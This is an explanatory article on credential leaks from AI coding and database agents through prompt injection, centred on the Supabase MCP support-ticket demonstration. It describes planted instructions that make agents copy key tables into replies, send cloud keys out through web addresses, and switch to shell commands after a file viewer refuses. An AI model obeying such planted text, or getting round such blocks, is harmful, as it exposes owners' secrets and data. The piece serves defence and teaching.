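# How AI coding and database agents leak credentials when they treat user text as commands

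## How an agent comes to hold a key and read a stranger's text

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as running a database query or a shell command, to complete a task. Software companies use coding agents to write and review programs, and database agents to answer questions about customers and sales. Most of this work requires a credential, which is a secret such as a token, key or password that a system accepts as proof of permission. It also involves reading text written by strangers, such as a customer's support ticket, a bug report on a public project or a web page. If a stranger writes a request into that text and the model carries it out, the agent can reveal the credential or the data it unlocks. Researchers have demonstrated such leaks in many products, and attackers have used the same method against real targets.

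### Tokens and where they sit

A token is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. GitHub, a service where developers store and share code in repositories, issues personal access tokens that carry their creator's permissions, except any the creator chose to leave out. The command-line software still asks for a username, but GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains that the username isn't used to authenticate the user. Someone who steals a token therefore needs nothing else to use its permissions.

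How much the thief gains depends on the token. GitHub's older "classic" tokens give access to every repository their owner can access. With the newer "fine-grained" tokens, the owner picks particular repositories and actions, such as reading code without changing it. GitHub recommends the newer tokens but lists jobs they cannot do, such as working across several organisations at once, so people have a reason to keep the broad ones. Databases and cloud platforms also issue service-level credentials, which carry the authority of a whole service or administrator rather than one end user.

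A language model only produces text, so to act, it writes a request that the program around it sends to a database or code host. The agent needs a credential because these services reject requests without valid proof of permission. Developers often make the connection through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes it as an open standard for linking AI tools to data sources. An MCP server is a program that offers tools and data to an agent through this protocol. According to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), the server supplies a list of tools with a description of each in ordinary language, and the model reads the descriptions to choose among them. By July 2026, developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according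 to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

One common place to keep the credential while the agent works is an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, like the Model Context Protocol (2025) version, directs MCP servers that run on the user's own machine to take their credentials from environment variables. A remote server instead receives a token with every web request. Programs normally pass their environment variables to any program they launch, so an agent that can run shell commands can often print any secrets those variables hold.

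Many developers write the key into a configuration file, which is convenient but error-prone. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from a company that searches for exposed secrets, counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked. Anyone could obtain these keys without tricking an agent, because their owners had published them. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides that tell users to put keys in such files.

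With databases, the MCP server usually holds the password. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 254 public database servers, describes the normal arrangement. The server reads the password from its environment or configuration, opens a connection, and passes along the model's queries, so the model never needs to read the password. But the database checks only the credential on the connection. It has no information about who prompted the query or what job the company installed the server to do.

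Workflow secrets are another kind of credential, used in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. A workflow is an automated job that runs when something happens in a code repository, such as when someone opens an issue. (An issue is a bug report or request; on most public projects anyone with an account can file one.) GitHub runs the job on a temporary machine called a runner, and the job's steps may include calling an agent. For each job GitHub creates a new token that works only on that repository and expires when the job ends, or after six hours at most on GitHub's own machines. If that token lacks the permissions a job needs, developers can store a personal token as a secret and pass it to the workflow instead, and a personal token need not have an expiry date. So a stranger who opens an issue may be able to start a job on a machine that holds a credential, and also choose the text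 that the job will process.

### One sequence of text

An agent takes in text from several sources. The operator, who built or configured the agent, writes standing instructions, the user types a request, and the tools return results such as table rows, files or the body of a ticket. The application joins all of this into one sequence, with markers to show where each part begins, and the model computes a likely continuation, one word fragment at a time. (These fragments are also called tokens, but they are unrelated to access tokens.) If the continuation is a tool call, the application runs the tool, appends the result to the sequence and runs the model again. This is how a stranger's ticket ends up in the same sequence as the operator's instructions.

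Models learn in training what the markers mean, and nothing outside the model enforces them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", so a model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. Developers have since trained models to resist planted commands, with marked success in some tests, but this resistance is still a learned tendency, and rewording a command may change how the model responds.

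Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 for text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if its operator or user had written it. The name comes from SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that the database treats the input as a value whatever it contains. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that this history gives false comfort, because a language model has no separate channel for data and only predicts the next fragment of text. He doubts that anyone will ever prevent prompt injection in the same way. This explains the interest in designs such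 as CaMeL, which put the separation into ordinary software around the model.

David C illustrates the attack with a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. Specialists call this indirect prompt injection, and the candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system to do it. Willison distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a person persuades a model to say something its maker forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the maker, so developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as somebody else's problem.

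Command injection is a separate, older fault in which ordinary software passes untrusted text to a shell or interpreter, which runs part of it as code. It doesn't require any error by a model, and programmers know how to fix it. It matters here because the scripts that run alongside agents handle the same titles, names and messages as the model.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers described the underlying mistake long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a case at the timesharing company Tymshare involving a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write in its system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that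 the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

In Hardy's account, the compiler had its own authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it could not specify which to use for a particular write. Tymshare first added a way for programs to declare whose authority they were using, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records has no capability for them to give.

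An agent with a powerful credential is open to the same abuse. Ma and colleagues demonstrated this with a database server that was meant only to produce reports but had a password with administrator rights. When hostile text reached the model, the server sent a command to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database ran the command and logged it as a normal operation by an authorised account.

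The agent is harder to fix than the compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because a model has to infer from the text itself whose request it is handling, and whoever wrote the text can lie. David C therefore recommends limiting what a confused model can do, and passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. The rule is simple, but it would limit what many products can do. An agent reading a stranger's support ticket would have the stranger's access to the company's database, which is normally none, so it could not look up the order that the ticket is about.

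### Three conditions for a leak

Under Willison's more permissive test, an agent can leak data when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The third element, the exit channel, is any route by which data the agent has read can reach an attacker, such as a ticket reply, a public comment, a web request, or an image that loads from an address containing the stolen text.

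Suppose a bicycle shop has an agent that reads incoming messages, looks up orders in the customer table and sends replies. A stranger asks for another customer's home address, wording the message so that the model takes it for an instruction from the shop. The agent looks up the address and sends it. The shop could have prevented this by restricting any one of the agent's three abilities. Without access to the customer table, the model may still follow the instruction, but it has no address to send. If the agent reads only notes by the shop's own staff, the stranger's message never reaches it. If the agent can only write summaries for a screen in the back office, the address may appear there for staff to see, but the stranger never receives it.

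That last version holds only if the screen itself can't send data out, and designers regularly miss ways that it can. Willison's running log, *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, includes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to its own user's inbox. The messages could contain images from outside websites, so opening a message could leak data. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor got files out of Anthropic's Claude Cowork, which by default allowed web traffic only to an approved list of sites. The list included Anthropic's own service, and the planted text made the agent upload the files there with the attacker's key.

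Willison still considers the exit the easiest of the three to cut without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI did this in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that restricts outgoing web requests but is not designed to stop planted commands from reaching the model. Willison has much less faith in filters advertised as catching 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through. The three conditions describe theft but not damage, since the server that deleted a table for Ma and colleagues needed no exit channel.

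### Losing the key, or losing what it opens

Sometimes an attacker can obtain the credential itself. In November 2025 PromptArmor demonstrated this on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in an attack that Willison also logged. A web page posing as a technical guide contained instructions in tiny text for the agent to collect the developer's cloud keys from a configuration file and include them in a web address. Antigravity's file viewer refused to open the file, so the model, Gemini, tried to read it with a shell command instead. The built-in browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included one where anyone can record incoming requests. Someone who obtains keys this way can use them from any computer, for everything they permit, until the owner cancels them.

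In other attacks the credential stays where it is, and the agent uses it to fetch other secrets. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, describes a demonstration in which an attacker submitted a support ticket containing instructions for a database agent to copy a private table of tokens into the ticket's thread. Hiding the password inside an MCP server doesn't prevent this, because the server uses that password to run the harmful query. After such an attack, the owner has to replace every secret in the copied table, rather than cancel a single stolen token.

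Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. An agent that summarises support tickets would then have a credential that can read the ticket table and nothing else, and that expires when the summary is done.

GitHub tells users to choose the fewest repositories and permissions that will do, and the Model Context Protocol specification says that applications should request only the permissions they need and ask for more when a server refuses a request. But the specification makes authorisation optional, and an application that asks for more permissions also asks to keep those it already had, so its permissions tend to accumulate as it works. Willison suggests assuming that any key a coding agent can read may leak, and giving the agent only keys to test accounts with strict spending limits.

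## The support ticket that asked for a table of tokens

General Analysis, a company founded in 2025 that tests businesses' AI agents for weaknesses and sells tools to defend them, demonstrated an attack in which a database agent copied a private table into a support ticket. The attack became widely known in July 2025. The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude. It was connected to Supabase, which hosts databases for web and phone applications and publishes an MCP server that lets agents query and change them. General Analysis staged the attack on an example application, so no real customer lost anything. The database worked correctly throughout, which is partly why General Analysis and Supabase could later describe the same events in seemingly opposite terms.

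### From the ticket to the leak

The application was a customer support system. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, written by the developer of an open-source tool for restricting agents, names three of the system's tables. The tables `support_tickets` and `support_messages` held customers' requests and the conversation under each one, and `integration_tokens` held keys to other services. Customers were supposed to see the messages on their own tickets but never the keys.

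Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* gives the most detailed account of the three parties who used this database and their different permissions. (Pomerium sells gateways that control what agents can access.) The customer, writing through a public form, could only create a ticket and add messages to it. The support agent, a human employee, could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. The developer worked in Cursor, whose agent reached the database through the MCP server and could run any query on any table. In Tansive's account, support staff use Cursor themselves. The attack works the same way in both versions because the agent's permissions come from its database connection, not from the person using Cursor.

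The attacker posed as a customer and filed a ticket. In one message, the attacker addressed Cursor's agent by name, presented the text as important instructions, and told the agent to read the table of keys and post the contents as a new message in the same ticket. The attacker didn't need a password or a flaw in the web form, but the message did name the right table. An outsider might have to guess that name or ask the agent to find it with the server's tool for listing every table.

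The attacker's message had no effect until the developer made a routine request, asking Cursor to show the latest support tickets. The agent loaded the database's schema (its list of tables and columns), then fetched the newest ticket and its messages. The attacker's message was now in the model's input with the rest of the query result. The model treated the instructions in it as part of the task and issued two more queries. The first selected every row of `integration_tokens`, and the second inserted those rows into `support_messages` as a reply on the attacker's ticket.

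The database ran both. When the attacker refreshed the ticket page, the keys appeared in plain text. Tansive adds that the attacker could then delete the message, which would remove the most visible sign of the theft.

Cursor normally asks its user to approve each tool call, so a developer who read the queries closely could have stopped the attack. But people who see many such prompts get into the habit of accepting them. Willison points out that most attacks of this kind require the user to have connected several MCP servers, each supplying one of the three conditions for a leak. Here a single server let the agent read the private table, read the stranger's message and write where the stranger could see it.

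### Why row-level security did not help

Supabase runs on Postgres, a widely used database program. Ordinary Postgres permissions decide whether a role may read a table at all, and Supabase's *Advisors* describes row-level security as Postgres's built-in way of controlling access to the rows within a table. The owner writes rules, called policies, and the database applies them to each query. A policy on `support_messages` might let customers read only messages from their own tickets. A customer who requests every message then receives only their own, even if the web page's programmer forgot to filter them by customer.

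Postgres roles with the BYPASSRLS attribute skip the policies. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* treats this exemption as separate from permission to read tables. The built-in role for reading all data doesn't include it, so an administrator who wants it has to add it.

Supabase's *Postgres Roles* lists the roles that come with every new project. Visitors who haven't logged in use `anon`, and logged-in users get `authenticated`. Supabase's web interface to the database uses another role, `service_role`, to bypass row-level security. A company needs a role like this for jobs that cover all customers at once, such as sending monthly invoices. The key for this role is a service-level credential, and Pomerium quotes Supabase's warning that such keys should never reach a browser or a customer.

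Under the policies, the customer never had permission to read `integration_tokens`, but the agent queried the keys using a role that the policies didn't restrict. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, because the agent used its own authority to carry out the attacker's request.

General Analysis wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, that Cursor's agent had elevated access through `service_role`, "which bypasses all row-level security (RLS) protections". Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) replies that MCP does not bypass these protections and that they "remain fully enforced". Its next sentence adds that a server may operate at a higher privilege, "as was this case".

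These two accounts are compatible. Supabase is right that the attack exposed no vulnerability in Postgres. Row-level security exempts privileged roles by design, and the database applied that exemption correctly. But an owner who read "fully enforced" could easily conclude that the policies limited what the agent could read, and they didn't. General Analysis was clearer about this, which is what mattered to whoever owned the keys.

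General Analysis may have named the wrong role when it said the agent connected with the `service_role` key, a claim Pomerium repeats. The server's setup instructions suggest otherwise. In an older version, copied in *Supabase MCP Server*, the first step is to create a personal access token. Tansive's replay of the attack also gives the server an account token and a project identifier, but no `service_role` key. Account tokens work with Supabase's Management API, which is used to administer projects, whereas `service_role` belongs to the separate interface that applications use to fetch their data.

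Supabase says that read-only queries run as `supabase_read_only_user`, but it didn't say in its September reply which role runs the server's ordinary queries. It is most likely `postgres`, the default role with administrator privileges. That would make no difference to the leak, because a role that owns a table normally skips the table's policies too. But a developer who searched their own setup for a `service_role` key and found none might wrongly conclude that row-level security applied to the agent.

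The account token also gave access to more than one database. Supabase (2026) acknowledged in August 2026 that until then a personal access token had all the permissions of its owner's account, in every organisation and project.

### Giving the agent a narrower role

If the agent had connected under the human support employee's role, the database would have rejected the query for `integration_tokens`, whatever text had prompted it. The agent could still have leaked other customers' tickets, since the support role can read those.

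Tansive's developer put limits of this kind in front of Supabase's server. Before each SQL query reached the server, a small script checked the tables it used against a list for the current role. A support engineer's session could use only the two support tables. A developer's session could use other tables but not `integration_tokens`, and when Tansive's developer replayed the attack in one, the script rejected the query for the keys. An operations engineer's session could read the keys but not the customers' messages, so the planted text would never reach a model with access to the keys.

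This is one replay by the maker of an early-stage product, who notes that ordinary Postgres roles could have done the same job for Supabase. It is also easy to leave a gap. The operations session's configuration blocked reads from `support_messages` but allowed them from `support_tickets`, so if customers write the ticket titles, instructions planted in a title would still reach the agent.

Programmers on the discussion site Hacker News raised a broader version of this problem. A typical database contains customer-written text in many places, and an attacker could put a command in the second line of a delivery address. An agent that never opens a support ticket could still read that command while looking up an order. A company that wants to keep strangers' text away from a powerful agent therefore has to find every column that strangers can fill in.

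Supabase publishes a separate MCP server for connecting an application's users through the web interface. In its September post, the company presented this server as a way to use an application's existing permissions and row-level policies. It suits an agent that acts for one customer, but the developer in the demonstration wanted to see everyone's latest tickets, which a customer's role would not have allowed.

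### Warnings around the query results

A Supabase engineer replied to a Hacker News thread about the attack, posted on 8 July 2025. The engineer wrote that a few weeks earlier the company had changed the server to wrap every query result in text that discouraged the model from following commands inside it. Supabase had also written automated tests to check that the attack failed against less capable models, which are more vulnerable to it. Even Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, did much better with the warnings, and the published attacks stopped working. The engineer called these changes mitigations and said that prompt injection remained generally unsolved.

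The description of the server's SQL tool, which the model reads when choosing among tools, contains a similar warning. PolicyLayer, which catalogues MCP tools, quotes its warning that results may contain untrusted user data and its direction not to follow instructions in them. The model therefore receives the warning before it runs a query and again with the result.

Several programmers in the thread thought this was the wrong kind of defence. One compared it to cleaning up a stranger's JavaScript and then running it with full trust, which the commenter thought had never worked. The warning is only more text alongside the attacker's message, and the attacker can include arguments against it. Supabase's tests showed only that particular attacks failed against particular models.

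The same commenter proposed two separate model contexts, one that would read tickets without access to the database and another that would run SQL but never receive tickets. Ordinary code between them would pass along only structured requests, such as "new tickets from this customer". Another programmer replied that a structured request still contains free text. A customer could choose a username that reads as a command, and the context with database access would then receive it. On this view, the restriction has to sit between the model and the database and limit the queries themselves. Designs such as CaMeL develop the idea of separate contexts much more fully.

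By September Supabase largely agreed with its critics. It published a post that listed, under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", the wrapped results, the tests on weaker models and experiments with classifiers, models that try to spot dangerous content. These measures had reduced the risk without eliminating it, and Supabase concluded that "guardrails alone aren't enough". It kept the wrapping, but warns in the November 2026 version of its documentation that the wrapping isn't foolproof.

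### Supabase's side of the argument

In its defence, Supabase also stated in the September post that nobody had reported a customer losing data through the MCP server. The "data leak" in the title of Pomerium's article was a demonstration. The absence of reports is only modest evidence that no theft took place, because the database would treat a query that stole data as a normal one from an authorised account, and the attacker could delete the reply that contained the keys.

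Supabase also argued that the weakness comes from the way language models use tools and isn't specific to MCP. It cited documented problems with GitHub's MCP server, a WhatsApp MCP server and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. These examples show that the problem isn't unique to Supabase, but two of the three are MCP servers, so they are weaker evidence that it extends beyond MCP. PromptArmor's attack on Antigravity is better evidence, because the agent took cloud keys with a shell command and a web browser. A co-founder of General Analysis took a similar view to Supabase's on Hacker News, writing that the problem was technically not the MCP server's responsibility. The co-founder blamed a combination of customers' text in the agent's context, models that can't tell instructions from data, and too much access for Cursor.

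The engineer who replied on Hacker News also complained that General Analysis hadn't followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages. Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. One commenter objected that Supabase's process required researchers to accept the terms of HackerOne, a company that handles such reports. Another asked what a private report would have achieved when the remedy was a request to the model and a note in the documentation. That is a little unfair, since advance notice would have given Supabase time to warn its users or change the server's settings. But Supabase could not have fully fixed the flaw, and people running agents on live databases had reason to want to know about it.

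Supabase had built the server to help developers design and test applications, and its main advice, given in September, was never to connect an agent directly to production data, meaning the live database that holds real customers' records. Developers can instead work on a separate copy filled with invented or anonymised records. The demonstrated attack would then, at worst, have copied some fake keys into a fake ticket. The advice is sound because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

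But many of Supabase's customers don't work this way, as the September post's author admits. The author first objected to how General Analysis had set up the server, but then accepted that "vibe coders", people who build software mainly by describing what they want to an AI, often have one database and develop on it while customers use it. They have no security team to object, and the author accepts that Supabase has to help them deploy safely. A test database also wouldn't work for the task in the demonstration, because a developer who wants to see the latest support tickets needs the real ones.

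### How the server is configured now

Since the demonstration, Supabase has started hosting the server itself. According to the Supabase documentation of November 2026, a developer gives the editor a web address, logs in through a browser and chooses an organisation. Nobody has to paste a token into a configuration file, which removes one common way of leaking a key. The login doesn't limit what the agent can do afterwards, so the developer has to do that through settings in the web address or by restricting a token's permissions.

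| Setting | What it restricts | If the developer leaves it alone | Effect on the ticket attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project scope | The agent reaches one project only | The agent reaches every project | None, if the keys are in the same project |
| Read-only mode | SQL runs under a read-only role, and most tools that make changes are off | The agent can write | Stops the reply to the ticket, but the agent can still read the keys |
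| Feature groups | The agent gets only the chosen groups of tools | All supported groups are on except Storage | Stops it if the agent has no tool left that runs database queries |
| Confirmation of destructive SQL | A person confirms queries that the server classes as destructive | On, where both the server and the editor support it | Probably none, since the attack only reads rows and adds one |

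Read-only mode is therefore not the default. The address that the documentation page first generates contains neither the read-only setting nor a project. This is less restrictive than the sample configuration Willison quoted from the documentation in July 2025, which was read-only and limited to one project. In July 2026, the page for the server's source code still recommended both settings. Supabase also told developers there that addresses copied from the documentation would have the settings filled in, which was no longer true for read-only mode by November.

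In 2026 Supabase added notebooks, which are saved collections of queries that anyone with access to a project can write. An agent with the Notebooks feature group can run them even when the developer has switched off the Database group, so a developer who wants the agent to run no SQL on the database has to disable both.

Supabase has also relaxed its advice about live databases. In May 2026 it told developers not to connect the server, which it said was designed only for development and testing, to production. By November it was telling them to connect to production "only when the task requires production evidence", and then to use one project, read-only mode, few feature groups and the narrowest query that would answer the question. The new advice is closer to how people use the product, but it makes safety depend more on settings that developers must turn on themselves.

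Token permissions have improved the most. In August 2026 Supabase began offering a small group of users tokens that cover only chosen projects and permissions. These tokens did not work with the MCP server at first, but they do now, and Supabase's *Personal Access Tokens* lists the permission that each of the server's tools requires. Tokens created on Supabase's website are limited in this way unless the user requests a full-access token, which the site marks as "Legacy". Full-access tokens also cover any project that the owner creates or joins later. Developers who connect through their own application registered with Supabase have less choice, because as of November the server still required write access to everything on offer.

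In its September 2025 post, Supabase promised permissions for particular tools and particular data. It has since added the permissions for tools, but none of the permissions it lists applies to a single table. The SQL tool requires permission to read the database, with no separate permissions for `support_tickets` and `integration_tokens`. An owner who wants an agent to read only one of them still has to create a Postgres role for the agent, like the one the support employee had, or put a filter such as Tansive's in front of the server.

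## What database agents are allowed to do, and what read-only access prevents

The developer in the support-ticket demonstration had connected an agent that could query every table in the database. Makers of other database servers often recommend equally broad connections. Ma and colleagues, who showed a reporting server deleting a table, also measured how much authority such servers request and how much their code appears to need. They found 272 repositories for servers that work with SQL databases among 10,862 records of MCP servers in two public collections. They examined 254 of these, since the other 18 were private or unavailable.

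### How much authority the servers request

For each repository, the researchers read the setup instructions, connection settings, and any SQL commands that assign permissions to determine what access the server's maker told users to grant. They then searched the code for hard-coded queries, code that assembles queries, and database calls. They sorted both the requested access and the apparent need into three classes: reading data, changing data, and administering the database. The last class covers changing table structures, managing roles, and unrestricted access. They counted a server as over-provisioned if its instructions asked for a higher class than its code used.

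By this measure, 207 of the 254 servers (81.5 percent) requested more access than they needed. Forty-seven explicitly requested root access, a superuser account (which skips permission checks) or all privileges, which in practice means complete control. In 31 of those 47, the code only selected and inserted rows. One maker recommended a superuser account for a server that only reads three tables of metadata.

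The researchers also found credentials written directly into the code of 46 repositories (18.1 percent). Excluding placeholders, they counted 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings, which combine a database's address with the username and password.

The 81.5 percent figure is less exact than it looks. Many database servers offer a general tool that runs whatever SQL the model writes, and the code for such a tool contains few queries to classify. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison misses queries set only at runtime, so a server that people use to alter tables could appear to need only read access. The three classes are also too coarse to identify a server that needs to read one table but requests read access to all of them, which matters a great deal when one of the other tables contains keys.

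The study also measured instructions, which an owner can ignore by supplying an account with fewer permissions. Many of the projects may have few users or none. The researchers could get only 123 of the 254 servers to run a query, because the rest had incomplete code, missing dependencies or other obstacles. The figures are good evidence of what developers publish and recommend, but weaker evidence of what companies run.

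### Four meanings of "read-only"

An owner who worries about what an agent can do will probably look for a read-only setting. People use "read-only" for at least four arrangements that prevent different things.

One way to restrict a database agent is to hide the tools that make changes, so the model doesn't get them in the server's list. This works if the remaining tools do fixed jobs, such as fetching a ticket by its number, but fails if one of them runs arbitrary SQL. Supabase's server, for example, has one tool for applying migrations, which are changes to a database's structure, and another for running SQL. Hiding the migration tool would achieve little if the model could make the same change with a query.

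Some developers try to keep access read-only by filtering each query's text. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, describes a server whose read-only mode checked that a query began with the word SELECT. The database software accepted several statements in one string, so a harmful statement could follow a harmless SELECT. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, used a list of forbidden inputs in its own Postgres server. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), the list was incomplete, and until version 1.1.7 an attacker could use specially written SQL to change data that the agent was only supposed to read.

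A program can have the database itself block writes by opening a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of statements that the database handles as a unit, and Postgres rejects any change to stored data until a read-only one ends. Anthropic's reference Postgres MCP server, which other developers could install or copy, opened a read-only transaction, ran the model's query, and then closed the transaction.

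Researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found a way to escape the read-only transaction, described in Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025). The server passed the model's text to a function that accepted several statements at once, so the text could include one statement that ended the transaction and then another that deleted every table. Postgres ran both because the ban on writing ended with the transaction. An attacker didn't need access to the server. It could be enough to tell a chatbot that used the server that the query was part of a database migration and should run exactly as given. Datadog published a working demonstration and reported no real attack.

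Another researcher had reported the same flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release, and Datadog reported it independently the following April. Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day. But in August the version that people install still lacked the fix, and developers were downloading it about 21,000 times a week.

A role without write permission is stronger than a read-only transaction because the agent's queries can't change it. Any statement in the session can end the transaction. Postgres would still check the role's permissions before running an attacker's deletion, and refuse it. Those permissions are stored in the database's own records, and an ordinary role can't grant itself permissions it lacks. This only works if the server logs in as the restricted role. If it logs in as an administrator and then switches to the restricted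 role, a planted query could switch back.

Datadog Security Labs recommended a restricted role in any case, but pointed out that it doesn't stop a query from changing the settings of its connection. The server reused connections, so the changed settings would apply to whoever used that connection next. An attacker could, for example, set a time limit of one millisecond and make other people's queries fail, which would disrupt the service without exposing any data. The corrected server sends each query in a form that permits only one statement, and discards the connection afterwards.

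A replica is a copy of the database that continually receives changes from the original. In the usual Postgres setup, it rejects changes to its data from every role, even an administrator. An agent that can connect only to the replica therefore can't damage the original tables. But the replica holds the same rows, including any keys, so it protects secrets no better than the original does, unlike a test database filled with invented records.

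A database role with broad privileges can still be dangerous when it is blocked from changing data. In a second bulletin, AWS (2026) described a flaw in the default read-only mode of its Postgres server. Planted text could lead the server to run a statement that passes data to a program on the database's machine. Postgres allows this in a read-only transaction because the statement doesn't change a table. The attack worked only if the agent's role was a superuser or had specific permission to run such programs. AWS again advised owners to use a role with minimal privileges.

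### Reading is enough to leak a key

Read-only access would have stopped some of the attacks researchers demonstrated in 2025. The support-ticket attack, for instance, relied on the agent inserting the stolen keys as a reply. In the July 2025 Hacker News discussion of that attack, someone from the security firm Tramlines reported a similar attack on the MCP server of Neon, another company that hosts Postgres databases. Willison replied that a Neon server with both read and write access met all three conditions for a leak by itself.

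A month earlier, Tramlines had demonstrated an attack involving Heroku, a service that runs web applications. mcp-security-workshop's *MCP vulnerability catalog* (2026) summarises it. The attacker planted instructions in an application hosted on Heroku, and an agent that processed the application's output transferred ownership of the application to the attacker. An agent with read-only access to Heroku could not have transferred ownership.

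An attacker who wants a secret may not need to write to the database. Supabase wrote that it built its read-only mode because most people worry first about a model deleting or changing their data, but it still considered prompt injection the main concern in that mode. In the discussion on frontpage, Willison recommended read-only access but told developers to be very careful about what else they connected to the agent. A second MCP server that can send email or make web requests gives an attacker a new way to get data out.

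An exposure in March 2026 shows how much an agent might find with read access alone. *Shared Context* (Pollock, 2026) describes an MCP server that a private equity firm had connected to Snowflake, a service for storing and analysing company data. The server was open to the internet and didn't require a login. Pollock's employer, the security company UpGuard, found that anyone could use it to read 8,385 tables. Several contained credentials, including administrator keys for AWS and other services the firm relied on. One table of API keys had 73 rows, and another table, according to its name, held users' keys in plain text.

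UpGuard notified the firm on a Friday, and the data became inaccessible the following Monday. Nobody had to trick a model to reach it, and Pollock doesn't report that anyone stole it. But the firm had set up the server for its employees' AI tools, and the same collection of tables included 9,767 raw emails. An outsider could have emailed the firm instructions for an agent that also had access to the keys. A read-only role would still have let the agent read both the email and the keys.

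### Granting tables and columns

The remedy is to limit which data the role can read, as well as what it can do with the data. Suppose a company wants an agent to answer questions about its support tickets. The database contains `support_tickets`, `support_messages` and `integration_tokens`, as in the Supabase demonstration. An owner in a hurry might create this role, leaving out the password here for simplicity:

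```sql
CREATE ROLE report_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO report_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public TO report_agent;
```

In these commands, a schema is a named group of tables, and `public` is the one Postgres creates by default. The role can read every table in it but can't change any of them. For read-only use, AWS likewise advises granting permission to connect and to read the schemas the agent needs.

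Suppose a customer files a ticket whose title tells the agent to read `integration_tokens` and include the contents in a web address. If the model complies, Postgres returns the keys because `report_agent` has permission to read that table. The agent can't post them in the ticket, but if it also has a web browser, it can send them to the attacker by opening the address.

A narrower role would look like this:

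```sql
CREATE ROLE ticket_agent LOGIN;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO ticket_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, title, status, created_at)
  ON support_tickets TO ticket_agent;
```

The customer's title still reaches the model, and the model may still try to follow it. But when the agent queries `integration_tokens`, Postgres returns a permission error, so the agent has no keys to put in the web address. It could still send out the titles of other customers' tickets, so the browser remains a risk, though the attacker would get much less from it. If the agent only needs to count open tickets, the owner can leave out `title` as well, so this table no longer supplies text that a customer wrote.

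Limits on columns are useful when a table mixes ordinary data with secrets. Willison asked Supabase for such limits in the discussion on frontpage, giving the example of a `password_hash` column in a table of users. When access is granted by column, a query for every column fails, so the agent has to name individual columns.

The owner also needs to check functions, which are programs stored in the database. Postgres normally lets every role call a new function, and some functions run with their owner's permissions. If such a function returns rows from the token table, `ticket_agent` could get the keys by calling it, even without permission to read the table.

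### MAP's ceiling for each server

Grants like these help only if the agent has its own database account. Ma and colleagues consider a separate, minimal account for each MCP server "a strong baseline", but they say people often don't create one because somebody has to coordinate accounts and permissions between the database and every server that uses it, while many servers will accept a connection string the company already has. If a reporting server and a maintenance server share an account, the reporting server gets every permission the maintenance server needs.

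The researchers' remedy is a program called MAP (MCP-Aware Privilege Enforcement). It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can identify the process (running program) that sends each message. The owner sets each server process's highest permitted access level to reading, writing or administering. MAP classifies each query by its first keyword. SELECT counts as reading, while INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE count as writing. CREATE, DROP, ALTER and TRUNCATE (which empties a table) count as administering. If a query needs a higher level than the process is allowed, MAP blocks the message before it reaches the database.

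Let *p* be the process, *m* the query it sends, C(*m*) the query's class and P(*p*) the process's ceiling. The classes are in the order read < write < administer, and the rule is:

Allow(*p*, *m*) if and only if C(*m*) ≤ P(*p*)

MAP allows a query when its class does not exceed the ceiling of the process that sent it. A reporting server whose ceiling is reading therefore can't delete a table, even if it logs in as a superuser. When Ma and colleagues repeated their deletion attack with this ceiling in place, the ordinary report ran and the deletion failed. They also ran the 123 working servers under MAP, and the legitimate operations they tried still worked.

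MAP added 28 microseconds, or 4.4 percent, to the average query. The delay was larger for the slowest queries, at 725 microseconds for the 99th percentile, but a person waiting for a model to write a query would not notice a delay of less than a thousandth of a second. Median throughput fell by 13.6 percent, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries a second, which could matter on a busy database server.

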